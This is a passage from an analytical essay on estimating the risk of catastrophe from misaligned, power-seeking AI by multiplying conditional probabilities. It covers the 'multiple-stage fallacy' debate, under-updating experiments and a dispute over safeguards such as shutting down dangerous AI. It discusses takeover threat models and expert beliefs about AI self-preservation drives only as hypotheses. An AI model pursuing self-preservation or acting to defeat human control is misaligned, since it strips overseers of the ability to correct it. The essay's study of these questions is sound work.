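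These judgements can change an estimate a lot. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 2.6% probability of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI, as described in a critical response by Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI. One of the five stages is a 60% chance that, if attempts at alignment fail, near misses lead people to shut the dangerous AI down. Without that stage the total would be 6.5%. In Harms's paraphrase, which Bentham's Bulldog accepted, this stage requires people to catch the systems behaving dangerously, shut them down, ban them worldwide, and keep development slow until somebody solves alignment. That is a lot to expect from a near miss, and Soares's pandemic example is a reason to think 60% is too high.

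Early arrival and fast take-off may also be negatively correlated, which would run against Forethought's argument. If developers push ahead now, the most capable systems may need nearly all the world's computing hardware, so a single breakthrough could not suddenly produce thousands of very fast copies. If they wait, unused hardware may build up (a "hardware overhang") and make a later jump more abrupt. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects racing ahead as suicidal because alignment is too far from being solved. That is a strong objection to racing, but early arrival could still go with a more gradual take-off.

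### Correlations between people's answers

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report provide a little data on whether people who give one premise a high probability also give high probabilities to the others. *Multiple stages of fallacy* converted the reviewers' probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. It then calculated the correlation between their answers for each of the 15 pairs of premises, and 13 of the correlations were positive.

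The analysis left out one anonymous reviewer, whose answers were incomplete, leaving 11. One of these, David Wallace, gave no figure for the last premise. Soares combined some premises, giving 95% to one that roughly covers incentives and alignment difficulty and 95% to another that covers the last three. The analysis estimated the separate figures by splitting each 95% into equal factors, about 97.5% for each of the two premises and 98.3% for each of the three.

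Recalculating from the published answers gives the same 13 positive correlations. The two negative ones both involve timelines, one with incentives and the other with high-impact failures. One of the positive correlations, between alignment difficulty and catastrophe, is so close to zero that it should hardly count. The result also depends heavily on Soares, whose answers are very high throughout. For five of the six premises, those answers come from the even split. Without Soares, only 10 of the 15 correlations are positive.

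If each of the 15 correlations were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of at most two negative ones would be 0.4%. The post's author reports this figure but says readers should put almost no trust in it. The correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same six sets of answers. The 0.4% is also only the probability of such a result under pure chance, which is different from the probability that chance produced it. The author wonders, too, whether the post would have included the calculation if it had come out the other way.

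*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly machine-learning researchers, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5. People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field describes these as two worldviews, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

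Participants' beliefs about the off-switch also correlated with whether they wanted AGI. Average agreement that we can always turn AIs off was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it. A general liking for AI could influence this factual judgement, but it is also reasonable to want AGI sooner *because* one believes it will be easy to turn off. Shared evidence may also play a part, since the least concerned participants were the least familiar with concepts from AI safety. The survey results are consistent with all three explanations, and with a response rate of about 10%, they may not represent the field well.

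### Why agreement across people is not dependence within one person

Neither the reviewers' answers nor Field's survey measures how a person's belief in one premise would change if they learned that another was true. For example, an optimist might give each of six premises 50% and a pessimist might give each 90%, with both regarding the premises as independent. Across the two people, answers to any two premises would be perfectly correlated, because the pessimist gives the higher probability every time. But neither person would change any probability on learning that another premise was true, so each could multiply their six numbers without error.

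Premises can also be dependent even when people's estimates of them are uncorrelated. If everyone accepted the two-world model with equal odds, everyone would give each premise an unconditional probability of 70%. Their answers would not vary, so they would show no correlation, but each person should still raise the later probabilities after learning that the earlier premises were true. In addition, Carlsmith's reviewers estimated conditional probabilities, so their figures may already include whatever dependence they saw.

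Correlation across people does matter to an outsider who doesn't know whom to believe. Someone who thinks the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right is in the same situation as in the two-world model, and should average their overall probabilities instead of averaging their probabilities for each premise and then multiplying the averages.

Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave usable figures for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's six figures and averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. Almost three-quarters of that 11.2% comes from two reviewers, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. An outsider who trusts all nine equally and takes their figures as conditional probabilities should use 11.2%. As the early premises come true, the outsider should give more weight to the reviewers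 who thought them likely, and those reviewers mostly gave high probabilities to the later premises too.

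## The multiple-stage fallacy charge and the defence of multiplying conditional probabilities

The best-known objection to multi-premise estimates began with Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Trump won it, and people who distrust AI risk estimates that multiply many probabilities still cite Silver's reasoning as a warning.

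### Silver's forecast

In the article *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame around the party convention. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

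By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Two remaining stages at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, put him at 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from that month, Yudkowsky granted that a low forecast in 2015 might not have been crazy. He objected that the 50% figures for the last two stages should have been estimated on the assumption that Trump had already passed the first four.

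The gap between 25% and 74% is weaker evidence against Silver's estimate than it looks. His 25% was an average over every way Trump could get through four stages, including narrow escapes, and Trump may have got through in one of the better ways. If that average was right, Trump's chances could have been 74% or higher in at most 34% of such cases, because 0.34 × 74% already accounts for the whole 25%. The market price was therefore mildly surprising on Silver's numbers but did not refute them.

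Silver's own later forecasts are more telling. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance in early January, before Iowa had voted. But Trump had passed at most two stages by then, and a 50% chance at each of the other four would have left him with 6%. Silver had therefore at least doubled Trump's chance of passing the remaining stages, which suggests that he had not originally allowed for what Trump's early survival would reveal about him.

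Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out that every candidate has to pass stages such as gaining attention, surviving scrutiny and doing well in the early states. If each of the 17 original candidates had a 50% chance at each of six stages, their chances of winning the nomination would total only 27%, though one of them was almost certain to win. An equal share would have been about 6% each, and Trump was leading in the polls. Silver could answer that some of the obstacles applied only to Trump, but that would mean some of his rivals had much better than even odds at most stages, so 50% is not a neutral guess when one is unsure. The statistician Peter Bruce adds, in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, that the choice of six stages was arbitrary. At 50% each, four stages would have given 6% and seven would have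 given 0.8%.

All three critics also accuse Silver of treating the stages as independent, but it is more likely that he set each stage's probability too low for a candidate who had already passed the earlier ones. Whoever gets through the last stage is the nominee, so an unconditional 50% for that stage would mean a 50% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures therefore make sense only as conditional probabilities, the chances of passing each stage once Trump had reached it.

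Silver gave a different explanation in his May 2016 essay *How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump*. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he wrote that he had made a big mistake and had not just been unlucky, and that most of the problem may have been that his early forecasts lacked a statistical model. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion thread, he says that 2% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate".

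The revised figure comes partly from counting past candidates who resembled Trump. Silver had found six or eight, depending on whom one includes, and all had lost. Someone who starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and then sees six failures in six attempts, should give the next attempt a 1 in 8 chance, or 12.5%. After eight failures, the chance is 1 in 10. Wang (2016), who forecasts elections at Princeton, says in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the new number is high enough to reduce the embarrassment but low enough to keep Silver credible, and doubts that Silver would have revised his estimate if Trump had lost.

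The new figure would have needed only a moderate change to the old list. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%, while six at 70% each give 11.8%, more than seven times as much. The difference between 50% and 70% is easy to miss when judging a single stage of a primary campaign.

### The three alleged faults

Yudkowsky defines the multiple-stage fallacy as listing the stages on the way to some outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying, and ending up with a small number. He used to call it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone, and Yudkowsky thinks that warnings against it can make almost anything look improbable. He alleges three faults:

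1. People multiply the wrong probabilities. Each figure should assume that all the earlier stages happened. Even people who know this tend to under-update, meaning that they change the later figures too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages moves them less than watching him do it.
2. People neglect other routes. There may be more than one way to reach a stage, so not everything on the list has to happen.
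3. People give middling probabilities. With enough stages, these push the product towards zero whatever the outcome is, and someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

An estimate can give every listed stage the right probability and still neglect other routes to the outcome. The product is then the correct probability that all the stages happen, but it is a mistake to treat it as the probability of the outcome. Yudkowsky did not think this mistake had mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more careful version of his post, counts it among the faults in Silver's estimate, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid any convention fight in the sixth. Removing the sixth stage would have raised Silver's figure only from 1.6% to 3.1%, so Yudkowsky's first judgement seems right.

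To show how high the later figures should have been, Yudkowsky split the markets' 74% into roughly 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention. He remarks that these would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up, especially to anyone who has read that events people call 90% likely happen less often than that. Arbital swaps the two figures, giving 80% for the delegates and 90% for the convention. The markets' 74% covered both stages together, so nobody could tell from it which stage was more doubtful.

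Yudkowsky writes that he has never used this style of reasoning and recommends that nobody else use it. In a passage Arbital quotes, he calls it "a doomed methodology". The three faults do not show that the method should be abandoned, because someone could accept all of them as warnings, check each figure against them, and go on multiplying. Arbital uses more guarded language, calling the fallacy "purported" and the problem with it "alleged".

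### The dispute about cryonics

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and said it contained the first two faults at length and encouraged the third. He did not say which of Kaufman's numbers were wrong.

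Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint before, in a comment on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, in which Kaufman collected answers from a group of people travelling home from a meetup. Its list gave 24 ways cryonics might fail, from relatives refusing to allow the freezing to a future ban on running people in simulation. Yudkowsky called this a "bias-manipulating" trick, because people's total probability of failure keeps rising as one divides the ways to fail into smaller categories. He said he could make success look almost certain by grouping the failures together and dividing up the ways to succeed.

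The answers make this harder to accept as a complete explanation. All six participants, including Kaufman, used the same list, and their estimates of success ranged from 65% to about 1 in 1,500. An estimate of 65% over 24 steps implies an average chance of success of about 98% per step, while Kaufman's average was about 74%. So at least one person was willing to rate many steps as nearly certain. The list may still have lowered everyone's estimate, but testing that would require comparing each total with the same person's direct guess.

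Much of the spread came from disagreement over whether current freezing methods preserve everything that matters in the brain. One participant saw no chance of failure there, while Kaufman put the chance of failure at 95% after reading a pessimistic comment by a neuroscientist. Without that item, Kaufman's total would have been about 1 in 75 instead of 1 in 1,500. An estimate of 1 in 75 is still low, but most of the difference comes from his view about brain tissue, not from the format.

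Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered each charge. His probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote to the original estimate had explained. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for example, covered only cases in which society had not already collapsed. He had looked for other routes to revival and found none that mattered. Doctors might revive the frozen body itself instead of scanning the brain, but he gave this a probability below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are so toxic. He also said he had not been a sceptic looking for a low answer, since he had wanted cryonics to work, had fixed a threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if the result had passed it.

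He was less confident on two points. His first version contained so many catch-all entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He accepted that this was too high and corrected it in the follow-up. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having watched all the earlier steps succeed. He had tried to do so, for example by assigning a low probability to simulating a person being too expensive, since a world that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. But he called the difficulty a weakness of the method and a reason to take its results less seriously.

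A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how much such an attempt might miss. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be safely frozen and stay frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be an explanation, and a simple one is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. The commenter thought that about nine in ten of the later failure probabilities should therefore fall, and doubted that anyone could find and apply all such explanations across some 30 steps. This is a much better criticism than Yudkowsky's own, because the commenter identifies a shared factor and the numbers it would change.

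Kaufman also defended the method in general. He thinks listing the steps makes people consider each one and protects them from the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to expect one's plans to go more smoothly than they do. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had two examples, too few to tell whether the method usually helps or hurts. His own example was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people will buy something. If 10% of visitors to a website put an item in their basket and 30% of those pay, 3% of visitors will buy. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate.

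That is believable, but a business can measure the 30% among people who have already filled a basket, so the figure is automatically conditional. Carlsmith couldn't observe a group of worlds in which misaligned AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, so he had to imagine one. Funnels support the arithmetic, which was never in doubt, but they are poor evidence about how well people can update on imagined events.

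More relevant evidence comes from a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time". They had good records, so the habit at least did not ruin their accuracy. However, this is one person's recollection, and it does not compare those forecasts with direct guesses about the same questions.

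### Whether it is a fallacy at all

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post disliked the name. One asked whether the fallacy is splitting an outcome into stages or making the particular mistakes that Yudkowsky describes. Yudkowsky did identify a mistake in Silver's estimate, the two 50% figures at the end of the list. In Kaufman's case, he relied on the name and on claims he didn't argue for, and the claim that was easiest to check, that the probabilities were not conditional, was false. Other readers also complained that once a pattern of reasoning has a name ending in "fallacy", critics can cite an example of the pattern and feel no need to show what is wrong with it. Another saw no evidence that the problem was common and worried more about people who are overconfident because of flimsy models.

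A user of the forum LessWrong later jokingly coined the phrase "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the chain rule is false. The joke was aimed at readers who remember the fallacy's name but forget the explanation. Yudkowsky himself accepts the chain rule, and his first complaint is that people fail to multiply conditional probabilities when they should. The user agreed that people treat optional stages as required and update too little on earlier stages.

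The multiple-stage fallacy is an alleged tendency to misuse a valid formula. The charge is that people who multiply conditional probabilities tend to choose numbers that are too low, or to forget that the formula covers only one set of routes to the outcome. In logic, by contrast, a fallacy is usually a form of argument that doesn't support its conclusion, whatever the subject, such as "If it snows, the train is late; the train is late; so it snowed." Multiplying conditional probabilities always gives the right answer if the inputs are right. The tendency could vary from person to person, and a particular estimate could be fine even if the tendency exists on average. To show that an individual estimate suffers from it, a critic has to say which number is too low and why, or describe a route that the estimate leaves out.

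Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages to estimate a 2.6% risk from misaligned AI. He responded to the charge by saying that his figures were explicitly conditional. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting how many things must be true for an argument to hold and not multiplying at all. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who had passed the first three stages would very probably pass the rest, whereas each step towards an AI catastrophe is controversial in its own right.

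Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that Bentham's Bulldog avoids the most obvious errors, but argues that telling oneself "this is conditioning on the earlier stages" does not remove the danger. That is correct, and it also applies to Kaufman's footnote. Stating that the numbers are conditional answers the charge that they are unconditional, but it does not show that the estimator updated far enough. The contrast with Silver is also less reassuring than Bentham's Bulldog suggests. Silver, a professional forecaster, gave each of the later stages 50%, even though it seems obvious now that a Trump who had passed three stages would pass the others.

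### Carlsmith's defence

Carlsmith knew about this dispute when he published his six premises. His 2021 report lists three possible biases, which correspond to Yudkowsky's three faults, and refers readers to both Yudkowsky and Kaufman.

He replies that very short arguments and direct forecasts can hide how much a conclusion requires, and that a bias in one method does not show that a different method is better. Direct guesses have their own biases, and some outcomes do need many things to happen. Ben Garfinkel's direct guess was about five times the total that the premises implied, which is worrying, but a critic would need some further reason to prefer the guess.

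In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares still worried that the report's probabilities were mostly a product of the format, since anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will get a low final probability if there are enough steps. Carlsmith replied that an argument has a kind of "true conjunctiveness", the number of separate claims it depends on, and that a good formulation shows exactly that many.

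Carlsmith's example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Refusing to split this into parts for fear of the multiple-stage fallacy would be a serious mistake. Each part is very improbable and remains so if the others happen, so one should estimate them more or less separately and multiply. Carlsmith thinks that overly specific forecasts about technology are often like this in a less obvious way. No general rule favouring fewer stages can distinguish such cases from Silver's. Carlsmith says this takes a "discriminating taste" for where an argument naturally divides. He thought that even the three-premise version of his own argument, given in his appendix, was close to the minimum, and that nobody could fairly call it artificially extended.

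If an underlying fact links the premises, Carlsmith recommends making that fact a premise. In Silver's forecast, the fact might be that Trump is a really effective campaigner. The forecaster would then estimate how likely this is, and also allow for Trump winning even if he isn't.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how this could have helped Silver. Suppose that in 2015 there was a 20% chance that Trump was a very effective campaigner, who would pass each stage with probability 90%, and an 80% chance that he was not and would pass each with probability 40%. His chance at the first stage is then 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40, or Silver's 50%. But his chance of passing all six is 0.20 × 0.9⁶ + 0.80 × 0.4⁶, or 11%, within the range Silver later called appropriate. In 1,000 such cases, Trump passes the first four stages in about 152 and wins the nomination in 110 of those. His chance after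 four stages is therefore 72%, close to the 74% in the prediction markets. Such numbers are easy to choose with hindsight, but one added premise is enough to reconcile an even chance at the first stage with Trump being a strong favourite by the fifth.

Even the lightning example involves some correlation. Carlsmith notes that if you did win the lottery just before New Year's Day, you should strongly suspect that whoever made the prediction has uncanny foresight. That would make the rest of the prediction more credible. Similarly, the steps in a chief executive's very specific plan for a company are correlated because the same person identified them and can push for each of them. Who drew up a list, and why, can therefore be evidence about whether its later items will come true.

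True conjunctiveness needs some interpretation, because the chain rule lets anyone split any outcome into as many steps as they like. Perhaps the most useful reading counts only the steps that remain seriously doubtful once the earlier ones have happened. The shark prediction has three such steps, while drawing 100 blue jelly beans from a jar whose beans are all the same unknown colour has only one, because the first bean shows the colour of the rest.

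On this reading, though, counting the steps requires first estimating the conditional probabilities, and Carlsmith and Soares disagree about those. Carlsmith gives two of his later premises only 40% each. Soares, filling in the same six premises quickly, put every premise after the one about timelines at 90% or higher. For Carlsmith, the argument has several doubtful steps, while for Soares, most of the doubt is resolved once it becomes feasible to build the systems.

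Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others are not, but he still thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low. According to Rob Bensinger's summary of his reply, Soares expected the format to mislead anyone without considerable skill at making conditional probabilities extreme enough, and saw no evidence of that skill in the report.

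## Whether people update enough on the earlier premises

If Soares is right that most people don't make their conditional probabilities extreme enough, multi-premise estimates will tend to be too low even when the people making them know the chain rule and try to follow it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If the early stages of a predicted story come true, the world probably contains something that favours the later stages as well.
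2. The correct conditional probabilities for the later stages are therefore well above the figures that seem reasonable today.
3. Supposing that something surprising has happened moves people less than seeing it happen.
4. So people set the later probabilities too low, and the product comes out too low.

The first two steps concern the evidence that the early stages provide, while the third is a claim about psychology.

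### How much the early premises reveal

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares supports the first step partly by pointing to *model uncertainty*, the doubt about whether one's whole picture is right. The future usually surprises people, so if the first stage or two that somebody named in advance do happen, that person's reasoning was probably sound, and there is less reason to hedge about the later stages.

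A simple model illustrates the size of this effect. If you know nothing about how reliable a forecaster is, and treat every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the forecaster's first prediction has a 1/2 chance of coming true. If it does, the second has a 2/3 chance. If that does too, the third has a 3/4 chance, and so on up to 6/7 for the sixth. Multiplying these gives a 1/7 chance, or 14%, that all six come true. Someone who keeps giving each prediction 50% gets 1/64, or 1.6%.

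The early premises can teach much only if they were improbable to begin with. Let E be the early premises and H any hypothesis, such as that Soares's picture of AI is right. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) ÷ P(E)

Learning that E is true can multiply the probability of a hypothesis H by at most 1/P(E), because P(E|H) cannot exceed 1. Carlsmith gave his first two premises a joint probability of 52%, so learning that both are true can raise his confidence in any hypothesis by a factor of at most 1.9. His first four premises have a joint probability of 13.5%, which raises the limit to 7.4. Kaufman's cryonics figures imply a 3% chance of being safely frozen and staying frozen, so the limit there is more than 30. Under-updating is therefore a bigger concern late in Carlsmith's list than early in it, and bigger still for lists that begin with improbable steps.

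A low estimate can also come from disagreement about the premises, as well as from failing to imagine the earlier ones being true. Carlsmith told Soares that he puts more weight on optimistic possibilities about, among other things, how easy alignment is, how gradual take-off will be, and how well people will correct mistakes. He therefore has real doubts about many premises that Soares puts above 90%, and "this adds up". Imagining the earlier premises more vividly would not change most of these opinions. But his list also includes the possibility of "some crucial aspect of this discourse being confused/mistaken", which applies to every premise and should become less likely as the early ones come true. If he allowed for it in full at each premise, he counted it several times.

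### Supposing and seeing

Carlsmith came to think that he had made this kind of mistake. In a 2023 essay, he writes that he noticed the problem soon after releasing his report. He had put 65% on APS systems being feasible by 2070, so his 5% total implied that he would feel about 92% sure things would be fine once he saw such systems. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If his 65% estimate is unchanged, his revised total of more than 10% implies a risk of more than 15% once such systems can be built.

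He describes other cases in which his gut feelings lagged behind his explicit beliefs. In one, researchers put 25 artificial agents into an environment like the computer game The Sims, and a picture in their paper made him feel that we are more likely to be living in a simulation. But he would already have thought it very likely that somebody would build such a thing, so he should have learned almost nothing from the paper.

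If people believe one thing when they suppose a premise is true and another when they see that it is true, at least one of the beliefs is wrong, but the earlier belief may be the correct one. Carlsmith points out that someone with a phobia of flying will feel more worried on the plane and should not adopt that worry in advance. On AI, he trusts his future self more than his present self, because he will know much more by then. He adds that he should also defer to his future self if that self turns out to be less afraid.

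Psychologists have tested, at least for simple questions, whether people judge probabilities more accurately after learning a fact or after only supposing it. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) asked 60 Princeton students about Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential election results. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Clinton had won or lost a swing state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second state. Another group made the estimate after only supposing the first result. A control group estimated the chance for the second state without hearing about the first.

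The average answers were 64% for those who learned the result, 53% for those who supposed it, and 51% for the control group. Learning the result therefore raised the average by 13 percentage points, while supposing it raised the average by only 2, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The two states had the same result in 60% of cases, so the average answer was 7 points too low among those who supposed the result and 4 points too high among those who learned it.

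The learners were also much better at telling the cases apart. Their answers averaged 72% when the two results matched and 50% when they did not, compared with 55% and 48% for the supposers. On a standard measure of error, the supposers did no better than someone who always answers 50%.

Zhao and colleagues also ran two experiments with decks of cards. Each card showed a dog or a duck, and a green or yellow square. Students briefly saw all the cards in a deck and then drew one face down. The learners saw half of their card, such as the green square, and estimated the probability that the card showed a dog. The supposers estimated the same probability after being asked to suppose that the square was green. The learners' estimates were off by an average of 9 points in the first experiment and 13 in the second, while the supposers' were off by 16 and 21.

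In both card experiments, the two groups gave almost the same average answer. This is little evidence against under-updating, because the experimenters chose at random whether to ask about dogs or ducks (or about green or yellow), so the correct answers would average about 50% whatever the decks contained. The answers' distance from 50% is more informative. Calculated from the contents of the decks, the correct answers were on average about 13 points from 50% in the first experiment and about 30 in the second.

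| Average distance from 50% | First card experiment | Second card experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 13 points | about 30 points |
| Learners | 14 points | 23 points |
| Supposers | 19 points | 18 points |

The supposers' answers were about equally far from 50% in both experiments, although the second set of decks called for much more extreme answers. Their answers were too extreme in the first experiment and not extreme enough in the second. This is more consistent with people responding poorly to suppositions than with their always answering too cautiously. But in the election task, which is more like forecasting, the supposers did move too little.

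Such errors could compound over a series of premises. If someone gave 53% to each of five later premises when 64% was correct, the product would be too low by a factor of 2.6. But nobody in these experiments had to suppose five things at once, and the participants were students answering questions about an election from their early childhood. An experienced forecaster might do better. However, a trillion dollars of damage by misaligned AI is much harder to imagine than an election result in Virginia. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the participants who were asked to suppose something lacked imagination, and illustrate the difficulty by asking whether you could predict what you would believe if lions appeared in your neighbourhood.

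Stroessner and Hahn (2025) observe that most research on how ordinary people reason with probabilities has studied how they respond to learning new evidence, rather than how they reason when supposing something is true. The three experiments make under-updating plausible, but they don't show whether people who make multi-premise estimates of AI risk under-update, or by how much.

### When a rival predicted the early premises

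If a pessimist expected an early premise that a sceptic doubted, the sceptic should trust the pessimist's model more once the premise comes true. According to the 2023 LessWrong analysis that calculated correlations between the reviewers' answers, people find this update especially hard. This situation is common because people usually estimate the risk from AI in response to somebody who thinks it is high.

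The analysis compares updating on the earlier premises to trading. Suppose you bet against the market's price for Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and lose money each time. On Thursday you would hesitate to bet against its price for Boeing, even if your reasons had nothing to do with the first three bets. You still wouldn't know how to value Boeing any better, but you would have learned to trust the market over yourself. According to the analysis, people probably under-update mainly because it is hard to imagine coming to agree with a way of thinking that they don't yet understand.

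Updating on the earlier premises is less straightforward for AI than the comparison with Boeing's stock suggests. Boeing has a single market price, and most traders have long failed to beat the market. For AI, several rival models make the same early predictions, so seeing those predictions come true doesn't show which model is right.

An early premise turning out true is also weak evidence for a rival model if the premise turning out false would not have counted against that model. Carlsmith complains that some people who worry about AI seem to treat alarming events as confirmation, but say that reassuring events prove little because everything might look fine until the end.

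The analysis also cites a mathematical result about *logical inductors*, idealised procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they compute for longer. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against a logical inductor while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a fairly simple program produces an endless list of statements, all consistent with the inductor's starting assumptions. As the list grows, the probability that the inductor assigns to the next statement, supposing that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100%, even if none of the statements logically follows from the others. In effect, the truth of the earlier statements becomes strong evidence for the next one.

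This illustrates the trading argument well, but it is little help with six premises. The theorem shows that the probability approaches 100% in the long run, but not how high it should be after two statements or five. Many simple programs produce the same first six statements and then differ on the seventh. A person with a theory about AI is also not a simple program, and a theorem about ideal reasoners cannot show that human reasoners fall short of them. The series 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 from the earlier model is a better guide to how much trust a few successes justify.

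One reader of the analysis calculated that a person has only an 8% chance of not underestimating any of the probabilities in a six-stage estimate. The reader put the chance at 90% for the first probability, falling to 50% for the sixth because later conditional probabilities are harder to judge, and multiplied the six figures. This may have been a joke, since the calculation is itself a six-stage estimate. By the analysis's own reasoning, 8% is probably too low, because someone who updates properly on the first few premises is more likely to do so on the rest.

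### A dispute over five ways to avoid catastrophe

Bentham's Bulldog's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, led to a more concrete dispute about updating. In the review, he listed five things that might prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The table gives his probabilities, along with a version in which the third and fourth safeguards are weaker.

| What prevents catastrophe | His probability that it works | Catastrophe still possible | With weaker later safeguards | Catastrophe still possible |
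|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% | 50% | 13.5% |
| Near misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% | 40% | 8.1% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% | 20% | 6.5% |

He conditions each figure on all the other safeguards failing, but the chain rule requires conditioning only on the earlier ones failing. The paraphrase he accepted from Harms conditions each figure only on the earlier failures, so the multiplication is valid.

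Harms also objected to the review's remark that many steps in the argument for doom are quite uncertain "if we take the outside view on each step". An *outside view* judges a question by how similar questions usually turn out, or by what informed people generally think, instead of by its details. Harms considers it a mistake to take the outside view when each step describes a very particular world. For example, experts would think differently about alignment research if they learned that ordinary training had failed to make superintelligent AI safe.

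Harms imagines estimating whether humanity survives a hundred years of superintelligence by giving each year a 99% chance of survival, which implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The chance of survival should be much higher in a later year like 2093, even though 99% might look like a reasonable outside view, because a world that has lived with superintelligence for decades has probably found some way to make it safe. Updating too little can therefore also make an estimate of catastrophe too high, when survival is the outcome that requires every step.

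Bentham's Bulldog made his remark about the outside view in reply to the point that many well-informed people give higher estimates than he does. He gave specific reasons for each of his five numbers. An outside view of the total does not clearly favour Harms either. A reader pointed out that the median estimate in a large survey of AI experts was 5%, and that expert forecasters have given less than 1%. Both figures are much closer to 2.6% than to near-certainty.

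The objection is much stronger where Harms goes through the reasons. Bentham's Bulldog expects better alignment methods to work partly because people can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the behaviour they want. But this stage of his estimate assumes that ordinary training, including reinforcement learning, has already failed. He also mentions training in many different environments, which he had used to argue that ordinary training would succeed. Harms calls this double counting and asks why the two stages are separate. Together, the 70% estimates for each stage imply a 91% chance that some alignment method works, which sounds much bolder than giving 70% at each stage.

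The last stage has a similar problem. Bentham's Bulldog suggested that an AI might fail to defeat humanity because it would need to run experiments that people would notice. But by that stage he has already assumed that people either did not catch the AI doing anything frightening or failed to stop it, so being noticed is much less of an obstacle. Correcting this alone makes little difference, because the total would rise only from 2.6% to 3.2% even if this safeguard had no chance of working.

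Harms also thinks 60% is far too high for the shutdown stage, and splits it into five steps, from an AI that frightens people to a ban that lasts. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five happening is only 33%. Harms borrows this calculation from Bentham's Bulldog, who had applied it to doom, and it has the weakness that Harms warns about. Governments able to stop a dangerous AI would be more likely to keep a ban in place, so 80% may be too low for the last step once the others have happened. Using 33% for this stage and leaving the other stages unchanged gives a total of 4.4%.

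Harms later added a correction after a reader, 1a3orn, pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog probably used "RLHF" to mean current alignment methods in general. Harms had taken the term literally, as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of an AI's answers shape its behaviour. Harms accepted that much of the criticism of the second stage might fail under the broader meaning. Another reader replied that Bentham's Bulldog had not used the term consistently in that broader sense.

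The correction makes 70% easier to defend for the second stage, because a wide range of methods is more likely to work than RLHF alone, but harder to defend for the third. If every ordinary method has failed, researchers need something new, and most of the methods that Bentham's Bulldog lists for the third stage are ordinary. Reducing that stage to 50% gives a total of 4.3%, and also reducing shutdown to 40% raises it to the 6.5% in the table. These figures are illustrative, but neither looks extreme for a world in which ordinary training has failed.

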